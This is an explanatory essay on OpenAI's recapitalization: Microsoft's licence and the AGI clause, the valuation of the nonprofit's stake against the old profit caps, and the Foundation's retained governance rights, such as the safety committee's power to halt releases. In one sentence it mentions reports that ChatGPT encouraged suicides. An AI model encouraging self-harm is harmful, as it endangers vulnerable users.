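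Microsoft's rights then grew with each investment. It invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and got wider rights to commercialize the resulting technology. In January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion more, and the companies expanded its rights again. The order does not describe the expansions in detail. Microsoft's executives already thought their position was strong by October 2020. Notes of one of their meetings include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which Gonzalez Rogers took to refer to OpenAI.

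Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had a historical reason to want rights in the technology as well as a share of the profits. In the 1980s IBM hired Microsoft, then little known, to develop an operating system for its personal computers and let Microsoft keep the rights to the software. Nadella feared repeating IBM's mistake. Oninvest's account of the trial quotes him: "I don't want us to end up as IBM and OpenAI as Microsoft."

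### The reservation of AGI

OpenAI promised that AGI would be "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", but this did not give the charity title to AGI. The partnership employed the researchers, so it would own any AGI they built, and the nonprofit would control that AGI as it controlled everything else the partnership owned. The promise did add a limit on Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement, which offered Microsoft a licence to "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would therefore have no licence to AGI itself.

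Before the recapitalization, OpenAI's public description of its structure gave the nonprofit's board the power to decide when a system was AGI. This power was unusual because the board could keep a model from OpenAI's largest investor by making a factual finding about it. But the Charter's test, outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work", is open to interpretation, so such a finding could easily have been challenged in court. The board would also have been opposing the company that supplied OpenAI's computers.

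Public descriptions differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void", but OpenAI's 2019 wording suggests that Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models and received none to AGI.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test for AGI in their 2023 contract. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. A profit figure is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, and an investor putting in $10 billion would understandably object to a clause that the other side could trigger at will.

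But the test measures how much money OpenAI's systems can earn, whereas the Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do. If several labs sold systems that could do most human work, competition might push prices so low that none of them could earn $100 billion. Microsoft would then keep its licence to a technology that met the Charter's definition of AGI. The test also put investors first, because the charity could withhold AGI from Microsoft only once OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay its early backers in full.

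### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

The October 2025 agreement ended the exclusion of models created after AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products now include them and run through 2032, Sherwood News reported, but do not cover consumer hardware. Until AGI, Microsoft's rights were exclusive, and it remained the only cloud company through which OpenAI could offer its models to developers. OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration.

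The agreement treated research methods separately. Fortune quotes their definition as "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft could use them until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The methods could help Microsoft train a rival to OpenAI's next model, so OpenAI had good reason to want the shorter term.

OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement does not mention research methods or the expert panel, so it is unclear whether the separate limit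 on the methods still applies.

Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, thinks the amendment largely approved what was already happening. OpenAI was already using Google's cloud, and in February it had agreed to let Amazon distribute one of its products.

This amendment ended the parts of the AGI clause that covered payments and exclusivity. The part that mattered most to the charity, the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence, had ended six months earlier, although Willison and the news site The Verge concluded that the clause ended with this amendment.

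The table gives the main stages. The investment figures up to 2023 come from FindLaw's text of the order.

| Date | What Microsoft put in or received | What its licence covered | How the deal treated AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Invested $1 billion, with a right to profits of up to $20 billion | One model, exclusively, for one year | OpenAI offered to license only "pre-AGI" technology |
| March 2021 | Invested $2 billion, with a right to redeem up to $12 billion | Wider commercial rights | No reported change |
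| January 2023 | Agreed to invest $10 billion, with a right to redeem up to $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Wider rights again | Reportedly, AGI meant systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Received about 27% of OpenAI Group PBC; OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Models and products through 2032; research methods through 2030 at the latest; no consumer hardware | Licence included AGI; a panel had to verify AGI before exclusivity ended |
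| April 2026 | Continues to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap | Models and products through 2032, no longer exclusive | AGI no longer affects the payments |

### How a licence reduces the value of title

OpenAI's companies kept title to the technology at each of these stages, but a long licence can take away much of the value of that title.

The invented model Heron, which earned its charity $60 million a year, illustrates the financial effect. Suppose the cloud provider now uses its own licence to win customers worth $400 million a year, and the company's revenue falls from $1 billion to $600 million. If the company's costs fall in proportion, to $360 million, and it pays the provider its fifth of revenue, $120 million, the remaining profit is $120 million. The charity's 30% of that profit is $36 million, although the charity has kept all its shares and the company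 still owns Heron.

When OpenAI sells access to a model directly, the OpenAI Foundation benefits through its shares in the company. When Microsoft sells a product built on the same model, the revenue goes to Microsoft, which since April 2026 has not had to share it with OpenAI. The Foundation could still gain indirectly if Microsoft's products bring OpenAI new customers.

The licence that Microsoft received in October 2025 lasts a little over seven years, longer than the time between the creation of OpenAI LP and the recapitalization. The models that existed when the companies signed will be obsolete well before it ends, so most of its value lies in models that OpenAI had not yet built. Anyone who bought the technology from OpenAI before 2033 would probably have to accept Microsoft's rights in it.

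A licence can still be a good deal for the owner. If Microsoft paid a fair price, the money makes up for the sales the owner lost. The April 2026 amendment also gave some value back to OpenAI by letting it license the same models to Microsoft's competitors. Wider distribution arguably suits a mission to benefit all of humanity better than exclusive rights for one company.

But a fair price does not solve the other problem in the Heron example, that a licensee may keep using a model after the charity wants it withdrawn. OpenAI's April announcement does not mention a right to suspend the licence for safety reasons, although the full contract may contain one. Under the original exclusion, Microsoft would have had no right to use an AGI system.

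### Could the charity have built the technology without Microsoft?

OpenAI's defenders can answer that without Microsoft there would have been little worth owning, and the funding figures support them. OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, according to the motion it filed in Musk's case, although it had announced $1 billion of donor commitments at its launch and Fortune (2019) wrote that wealthy backers had endowed it with that sum. Microsoft's three investments from 2019 to 2023 came to $13 billion, nearly 100 times the donations. The founders had already concluded in 2017 that donations would not pay for AGI. If the charity had turned Microsoft away, it would have kept full title to its 2018 technology, but that technology would be close to worthless today.

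This is a strong reason for Microsoft to have received a substantial return, but donors also funded the research team and early work that Microsoft needed, at a time when investors could not buy a share. When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard about Altman's commercial plans in 2018, he wondered whether the large donors knew. He doubted that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

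OpenAI also increasingly buys its computing power from Microsoft instead of receiving it as a contribution. Foley reports that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026. That is about $281 billion, more than 20 times what Microsoft had invested.

The argument that OpenAI had to give up rights to raise money is weakest for AGI. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion after OpenAI had publicly excluded AGI from the licence, so the exclusion did not prevent OpenAI from raising money in 2019. But by 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to recapitalize, and the 2019 partnership had restricted its ability to raise capital from others. The new agreement lifted that restriction, and Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In exchange, Microsoft got rights to AGI, among other things. The best defence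 of that exchange is that OpenAI needed more money than Microsoft alone would provide. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

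## Was the charity paid a fair price?

In October 2025 the OpenAI nonprofit exchanged its claim to the profits above investors' caps for ordinary shares in the company. The exchange leaves the charity better off if OpenAI turns out to be moderately valuable, but much worse off if OpenAI becomes the most valuable company in history.

### What the charity gave up and what it received

Besides those profits, the nonprofit gave up its power to manage the business directly. Press reports in November 2023 put its ordinary equity at about 2%, so nearly all the financial value of its old position came from its right to profits above the caps. In return it received a warrant and a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, in OpenAI Group PBC. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors and a veto over safety decisions.

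A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price. The Foundation's warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI says this is tested when the warrant expires, after 15 years. The further the price is above the milestone at that point, the more shares the Foundation gets. In many summaries, the condition is instead that the rise happens within 15 years, which would let a temporary peak count.

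To rise tenfold in 15 years, the share price must grow by about 16.6% a year. The milestone depends on the share price, not the company's total value, which also rises when the company sells new shares. OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the time of the deal. If it issues a fifth more shares by 2040, it will have to be worth $6 trillion, not $5 trillion, for the share price to have risen tenfold.

### From $30 billion to $167 billion

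In January 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, the *Financial Times* reported that the charity might receive about $30 billion. Investors had last valued the company at $157 billion, and it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) therefore puts the proposed stake at roughly 9% to 19% of the company.

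On 10 February a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. The board rejected the offer within days. Musk owned a competing lab and was suing to stop the restructuring, so he had reasons to bid that had little to do with OpenAI's future profits. Even so, after the bid, a charity's directors would struggle to justify accepting $30 billion, less than a third of what another buyer had offered.

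The bid may also have helped the charity keep some control. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, partly to fend off Musk. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. In September OpenAI's chair wrote that the charity's stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*).

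The first official figures since the deal come from a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained and reported on 1 December 2026. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the charity began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion of equity in the company, plus rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. Those rights are probably the warrant, since OpenAI has announced no other right to further shares.

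| Date | Amount | What it refers to | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | Stake reportedly under discussion | 9% to 19% |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | Musk-led bid for the nonprofit's assets | 29% to 62%, by the same valuations |
| September 2025 | More than $100 billion | Stake that OpenAI planned to give | Not stated |
| October 2025 | About $130 billion | Stake at the recapitalization | 26% |
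| 31 December 2025 | $140.2 billion, plus $26.8 billion | Equity, plus rights to shares | About 26%, without the rights |
| September 2026 | Close to $200 billion | Estimate by Not For Private Gain | About 23%, at a valuation of $852 billion |

OpenAI's soaring valuation explains only part of the large final sum, though *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, attributes the sum to it. At the October valuation of $500 billion, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The other $35 billion to $85 billion came from the larger stake the nonprofit got after pressure from two attorneys general, a hostile bidder and a public campaign.

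The Foundation cannot spend most of this money yet. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of the $130 billion exists only on paper. OpenAI's shares have no public market, and every share the Foundation sells reduces its stake in the company's future growth.

### The Foundation's present percentage

OpenAI has not published an updated percentage for the Foundation's stake since the recapitalization. A table of OpenAI's shareholders that circulated online in April 2026 gives the Foundation 25.8%, according to the news site Parameter, but someone seems to have compiled the table from public information. The table values Microsoft's holding at about $228 billion, or 26.8% of $852 billion. Both percentages are almost the same as in October 2025, which is suspicious because OpenAI had been raising tens of billions of dollars by selling new shares.

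Amazon's planned investment alone would have had a larger effect. If OpenAI issued new shares for all $50 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, a holding of 26% would fall to about 24.5%. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates the holding at nearly $200 billion, which is about 23% at the same valuation, though the campaign rounded its figure and may have used a different valuation. The true percentage is probably between 22% and 26%. The $20 billion that OpenAI was seeking in December, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, would reduce it by less than half a percentage point.

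OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity, which could cut the Foundation's 26% stake further. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whose shares it would use. If the company issued new shares, every holder's percentage would fall by a twentieth, and the Foundation's 26% would become 24.7%. If the shares came from the Foundation, its stake would fall to 21% and the other investors would lose nothing.

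### Comparing the caps with the shares

Let *C* be the total that investors and employees could receive under the caps, and *V* the value that the company eventually reaches. The charity's old claim would have been worth *V* − *C* if *V* was larger than *C*, and otherwise nothing. Its new stake is worth 0.26*V*. The two are equal when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or *V* = *C*/0.74. OpenAI has never disclosed its full caps, but if they total $1 trillion, for example, the old claim is worth more only above a company value of about $1.35 trillion.

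| Eventual value of the company | Old claim | New stake | Change for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion | Gains $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | None |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | Loses $2.7 trillion |

These figures leave out the warrant and dilution, the shrinking of an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. The warrant would narrow the gap in the last case but probably not close it. Obsolete quotes a report in The Information, based on an unnamed participant in the talks, which said the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. Even another $500 billion would leave the charity $2.2 trillion short of its old claim.

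Nobody knew in 2025 which of these outcomes would happen, so a fair price depends on their probabilities. Suppose OpenAI could end up worth only $0.5 trillion or $5 trillion, and the chance of the higher value is *p*. On average, the old claim is worth 4*p* trillion dollars and the new stake is worth 0.13 + 1.17*p* trillion. These are equal when *p* is about 4.6%, so a 5% chance of the higher value is enough to make the old claim worth more, even though the charity would have a 95% chance of getting nothing from it.

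Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. In the two-outcome example, half the company is the right price if the chance of reaching $5 trillion is about one in seven. That forecast is optimistic but not absurd for a company whose stated aim is to build AGI.

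However, a charity may reasonably prefer a secure sum to a larger expected sum that depends on one unlikely outcome. It may also value money more before AGI than after it. If AGI made society so rich that disease and poverty were easy to deal with, another trillion dollars for a charity would matter less than $130 billion does now.

### How large were the caps?

The example used $1 trillion for simplicity, but the real total may have been much lower. OpenAI's witness in Musk's lawsuit put it above $250 billion. The financial columnist Matt Levine had estimated about $272 billion, which Mowshowitz cites in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* but thinks was too low. If the total was $272 billion, the old claim is worth more than the new shares once OpenAI is worth more than $368 billion, and investors already valued it at $500 billion at the time of the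 exchange. By simple subtraction, the charity gave up a claim worth $228 billion for shares worth $130 billion, a shortfall of $98 billion before counting the warrant.

At a valuation of $500 billion, the exchange was even if the caps totalled $370 billion, which they could have. The cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment rose by 20% a year from 2025, and later investors presumably added more caps. If all the caps rose at that rate, a total of $272 billion would pass $1 trillion in a little over seven years. If the charity's old claim would have paid out only in the distant future, it was worth less than the valuation minus the caps.

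Mowshowitz concludes that the charity lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion. The higher figure cannot be right at the October valuation of $500 billion, because the charity's old claim would have had to be worth $630 billion, more than the whole company. It becomes more plausible if OpenAI was really worth $1 trillion, which is the price at which he expected it to go public and about twice what investors were paying. With caps of $272 billion, the old claim would then have been worth $728 billion and the new stake $260 billion, a difference of $468 billion.

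Critics have also cited a much larger number, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, who used standard growth models to estimate the worldwide value of AGI. His assumptions would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. With caps of $1 trillion, the charity's old claim would then pay $29.9 trillion and its new stake $8 trillion. Mowshowitz himself calls the projection "deeply silly" as a way to value the company. He argues more persuasively that most of the money OpenAI might make would come in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and the caps gave the profits above that level to the charity.

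Microsoft's exchange suggests that the investors did well. Its three investments entitled it to at most $92 billion in profits under the original caps, or $104 billion after one 20% increase in the last cap. Microsoft would have received that money gradually, and only if OpenAI made enough profit. It exchanged those rights for shares worth $135 billion, with no limit on how much they could return. Microsoft also gave up other contractual rights in the same negotiation, so the difference wasn't all a gift. But the charity, which had been entitled to everything above the caps, ended up with a slightly smaller stake than Microsoft.

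On these figures the charity was probably underpaid in money, unless the caps were well above the two public estimates.

### What is control worth?

A control premium is the amount a buyer pays for a controlling stake in a company above the price of the same shares in small lots. If a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder pays $130 each for all of them, the premium is 30%. Buyers pay it because control lets them replace the managers, sell divisions or merge the company with their own business.

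Appraisers usually estimate the premium from past takeovers of similar companies. If a company has two classes of shares with the same dividends but different voting power, appraisers can also compare the two prices. A more direct method is to forecast the company's profits under the new owner and subtract the forecast under the old one. None of these methods works well for OpenAI, because its shares had no public price and no closely similar company had been sold.

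Mowshowitz thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company, according to Obsolete, or $100 billion to $200 billion at a $500 billion valuation. The nonprofit's whole stake falls within this range, so by his estimate it may have received nothing for the profits above the caps.

But the nonprofit kept some of its control, and it should be paid only for what it lost. If full control was worth $150 billion and the nonprofit gave up half of it, the fair payment was $75 billion. The other $55 billion of its stake would then have paid for the profits above the caps. "Half" is an invented figure, and replacing it with a defensible one would require estimating how much more it is worth to manage a business than to appoint the people who manage it.

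Musk's bid has the same limitation as a guide to the price. His group bid for everything the nonprofit owned, including full control, but the nonprofit kept some of that control in October. The nonprofit's final 26% stake was a little below the lowest percentage the bid implied, and the control it kept could easily account for the gap. Like any takeover price, the bid also leaves out the value to the charity of being able to stop a dangerous model.

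### Does the warrant reward speed?

Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the charity a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution, which could bias its Safety and Security Committee. Suppose that in 2040, shortly before the warrant expires, OpenAI's share price is 9.5 times its 2025 level. Releasing a new model would raise it to 11 times, but the committee has doubts about the model's safety. If the committee delays the release until after the warrant expires, the charity could lose all its extra shares.

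This problem is serious near the deadline but much less so earlier. Because the test comes at the end of the 15 years, a six-month delay in 2027 costs the Foundation little if the company catches up by 2040. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the memorandum of understanding also forbids the committee to consider shareholder returns or market timing. That rule helps in theory, but the committee's members will still know what the warrant is worth.

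The old arrangement also gave the charity any growth in the company's value after investors had reached their caps. With caps of $1 trillion, a rise in value from $1 trillion to $5 trillion would have brought the charity $4 trillion. The same rise would now bring it $1.04 trillion, not counting the warrant. The old claim had no expiry date, so the charity could have waited for that money.

The ordinary shares may affect the charity's judgment more than the warrant does. While OpenAI was worth less than its profit caps, the charity could delay a profitable product and lose almost no money. Now a delay that reduces the company's value by $100 billion costs the charity $26 billion.

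### OpenAI's case for a simpler structure

Taylor argued that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. When it was complete, OpenAI said that the charity now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." This is a real advantage over the charity's old claim to profits above the caps, which OpenAI was a long way from earning. It had operating losses of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to the accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

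OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors in recent funding rounds had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment around the time of the recapitalization. According to Obsolete, investors might have been able to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI had not restructured.

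The charity could still come out ahead with a smaller share of a much larger company. Suppose the simpler structure doubles OpenAI's eventual value. With caps of $1 trillion, the charity's old claim would then have been better only if OpenAI would have reached more than $2.08 trillion without the change. If the new structure doesn't affect OpenAI's value, that threshold is $1.35 trillion. But if OpenAI would have reached $5 trillion under the old structure, the new one would have to raise its value to $15.4 trillion to leave the charity as well off.

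Critics doubt the structure had that much effect. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that caps of 100 times an investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but sees no reason to lift the caps on money OpenAI had already received. He also doubts investors would have asked for refunds, since they had invested when the company was worth less than $200 billion and it was now worth $500 billion.

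His argument about old money is strong, but it leaves out the investors' bargaining power. Microsoft could block the restructuring, and it had little reason to consent if only newcomers received uncapped shares. So the charity may have had to pay for its investors' agreement. It is a separate question whether the charity should have borne that cost, since OpenAI's own leaders had signed the contracts that gave investors this power.

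Altman gave a different reason in May 2025. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits below the caps, the charity gave up little. But the investors also gained little in that case, and Obsolete asks why anyone would work so hard to remove caps that were never going to matter. Wanting ordinary shares that could trade on a stock exchange explains some of that effort, but not why the charity's percentage had to be as low as 26%.

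OpenAI's growth since the deal is consistent with its argument but doesn't prove it. Its valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion by June 2026. But Anthropic, a competing lab founded by former OpenAI employees, had reached $965 billion by then, according to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. Investors were paying far more for leading AI labs in general, so some of OpenAI's growth would probably have happened under the old structure.

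### Who checked the price?

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser "to fully analyze the proposed transaction", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One of her three stated aims was fair treatment of the nonprofit, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Her announcement includes neither a valuation nor Moelis's conclusion about the price. She stated that she did not object, which is weaker than finding that the price was fair.

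OpenAI's board had its own independent financial advisers, approved the terms unanimously, and assured California's attorney general that the recapitalization was fair. The directors were supposed to represent the charity, but they also oversaw the company that needed the deal, and all but one went on to sit on both boards. This made an outside check on their figures especially valuable.

The public still cannot check this, because Moelis's analysis, the reports of OpenAI's advisers, the full schedule of caps and the warrant's formula remain private. *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), by the research firm PitchBook, warns that even professional investors cannot estimate their dilution, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

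A stock market listing should reveal more about the warrant, since a company selling shares to the American public normally has to describe such rights in its prospectus. OpenAI has less reason to publish the caps it abolished, and unless it does, outsiders can only estimate what the charity's old claim was worth.

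## What rights does the charity keep over the technology?

The OpenAI Foundation cannot outvote the company's other shareholders, who held 74% when the recapitalization closed. Its power over OpenAI's technology comes from special shares, a safety committee and contracts with the company. The main public source for these is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI signed it on 27 October 2025, and in return Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, with nearly the same conditions, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary. The two states' conditions leave the Foundation with considerable control over the technology and broad access to it, but not ownership.

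### Directors and vetoes

Only the Foundation holds Class N common stock. While it keeps these shares, its board alone can appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and the board can also remove them. These powers do not depend on the size of the Foundation's ordinary stake, so they do not shrink when the company sells new shares.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its stated mission;
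- merge with another company, or sell itself or the group's material assets;
- create more Class N shares;
- create other shares that can vote in elections of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- change its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder;
- amend its corporate governance guidelines.

The veto over sales is the most important of these rights for ownership. Under such a rule, the company that owned Heron, the invented model, would need the charity's consent to sell the weights to a rival. But the memorandum refers to a "sale of material assets" and does not mention long exclusive licences, which can take away much of the value of ownership. The full transaction documents may define a sale more broadly.

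The veto over the mission prevents shareholders from voting for a new purpose, which they could do in an ordinary company. The company must also publish OpenAI's Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI makes the unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain agrees that the Charter is important, but points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

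### The power to halt a release

When OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). Its present authority comes from a written consent that the nonprofit's board gave on 15 September 2024.

Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation and must not move to the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Otherwise, OpenAI could keep the committee from intervening in a release by setting loose thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company. The first chair under these rules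 is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

The memorandum is less clear about whether the committee can stop OpenAI from training a model or using one internally, or can withdraw a model already on sale. The phrase "mitigation measures" probably covers all of these, since the committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment. But the committee has authority only over OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, so whether Microsoft had to stop using a withdrawn model would still depend on Microsoft's licence.

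Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because OpenAI has published neither the 2024 written consent nor the contract. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract by September 2026, including whether it was still in force. The memorandum defines the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but nobody has published a description of that practice. California's attorney general is better placed to answer these questions, because OpenAI must give him the contract and any material amendment to it, and must notify him before any material change to the committee's authority.

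### Free use of models and staff

In 2019 the charity handed its researchers and technology to the business it controlled. The memorandum gives the charity a right to call on both. Under a Support and Services Agreement, the company must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with whatever it reasonably needs for its mission, including advanced research, intellectual property, models, the tools developers use to connect to them, and time from the company's employees. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

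These are much better terms than a customer gets. The Foundation could ask for an unreleased model and 20 of the company's engineers to look for new antibiotics. The company could not charge for this help, or refuse because it had more profitable work for them.

One of the charity's original aims was to open-source its technology when applicable, but the Foundation probably could not use its access to publish a model's weights. Any arrangement for sharing research or intellectual property must "preserve the value of the intellectual property", and weights lose most of their commercial value once anyone can download them.

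The Foundation also needs people who know what to ask the company for. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the Foundation was "not a research organization" and described it as a grantmaking one. OpenAI has not published the Support and Services Agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company has supplied.

### Who owns the intellectual property?

The passage about preserving value is also the closest the California Attorney General's memorandum comes to saying who owns the technology. It refers to the intellectual property "of the NFP or the PBC as the case may be", where the NFP is the Foundation and the PBC is the company. It does not list what either owns. Another paragraph records that the Foundation holds charitable assets in California, but not whether any of them are technology.

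The company and its subsidiaries probably own almost all of the technology, given the 2019 transfer and the models the business has trained since. This reading fits Delaware's summary, which describes the Foundation's access to "the PBC's" research and intellectual property.

California's wording leaves room for exceptions, which could become valuable. Suppose the Foundation borrows the company's engineers and an unreleased model for its antibiotics project, and the work leads to a promising drug. The patent might belong to the Foundation, which ran and paid for the project, or to the company, which employs the engineers. The memorandum does not settle who would own it, although the Support and Services Agreement may.

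The Foundation can stop the company from selling the models, but it cannot sell, license or publish them itself.

### When directors must ignore shareholders

The directors of a PBC normally balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. OpenAI Group PBC's certificate of incorporation makes an exception for "safety and security issues", on which its directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

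Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would earn $3 billion in its first three months on sale. Its testers think criminals could use the model to attack hospital computers, and they want three months to fix the problem. Because this is clearly a safety issue, the directors may not treat the $3 billion shareholders would gain as a reason to release the model immediately. If they decide to release it immediately for some other reason, the Safety and Security Committee can still stop them.

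But the rule doesn't guarantee caution. A director could argue that the mission favours release, because doctors need the model now or because a less careful competitor will otherwise take the lead. She could even count the revenue lost by waiting as a reason for release, if she believed that OpenAI needed the money to influence how AGI turns out. That argument would be hard to distinguish afterwards from an ordinary commercial one. Not For Private Gain therefore proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons for important decisions when it makes them.

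Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require independent tests before any frontier model goes on sale, and OpenAI's directors must decide whether to spend $50 million lobbying to defeat it. The lobbying is arguably a safety issue, because the bill is about safety and would apply to OpenAI. However, the committee's stated remit is OpenAI's safety and security practice in developing and deploying models, and lobbying is not part of developing or deploying them. If the lobbying isn't a safety issue, the directors may weigh what the tests would cost shareholders, and the committee has no vote.

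Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. This gap could be serious, since a law that binds every lab may affect safety more than any one release. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

The attorneys general seem to understand safety broadly, at least for products. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment, as Obsolete reported. On this view, safety includes preventing harm to a single user as well as catastrophes. It is still unclear whether they would extend this view to OpenAI's political spending.

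### How the Foundation could lose control

The Foundation's board may give up its Class N stock. The memorandum leaves this decision entirely to the board, which now has 11 members, so six votes would normally be enough. The Foundation would then lose its power to appoint directors and all its vetoes. The committee's approval right and the access agreement rest on separate contracts, which could continue. The rule that directors may consider only the mission would remain in the company's certificate at first, but the Foundation could no longer veto an amendment to remove it.

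The directors could not give up the stock lightly, because they would still owe duties to the Foundation and its mission, and the rule in *Oberly* against threatening a charity's goals would still apply. Giving it up would probably count as a change of control, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to one. But investors might one day offer a very large sum for ordinary voting rights, and the board would then have to decide again whether money can replace control.

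Other shareholders can weaken the Foundation in a more limited way, by removing directors. The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but it does not describe the Foundation's power to remove them as "sole". Obsolete's summary incorrectly gives the Foundation sole authority over both. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's certificate, shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three of its nine members.

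Such a vote would be hard to win against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need 66.7% of the total. They held 74% in October 2025, so nine-tenths of their shares would have to back the removal. They could not succeed without Microsoft, because the rest held only 47%. Even if they removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so shareholders cannot install their own candidates. But the threat of removal might make a director less willing to support an expensive delay.

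OpenAI's planned stock market listing adds some uncertainty. Nothing in the memorandum ends the Class N powers when the company goes public, and the Foundation must still approve most new shares that can vote on directors. But Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing and any later rearrangement of the share classes.

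### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company. OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance". The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human interests) from 2017 to 2021. The Foundation announced in September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

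Christiano's appointment met a deadline in the agreements with the attorneys general, which required a second director outside the company's board within a year. Critics who graded OpenAI's first year in the *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that it had met the minimum requirements but not the intent. The vote count supports their conclusion, because Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes for the Foundation to dismiss the company's board, all from directors who also sit on that board.

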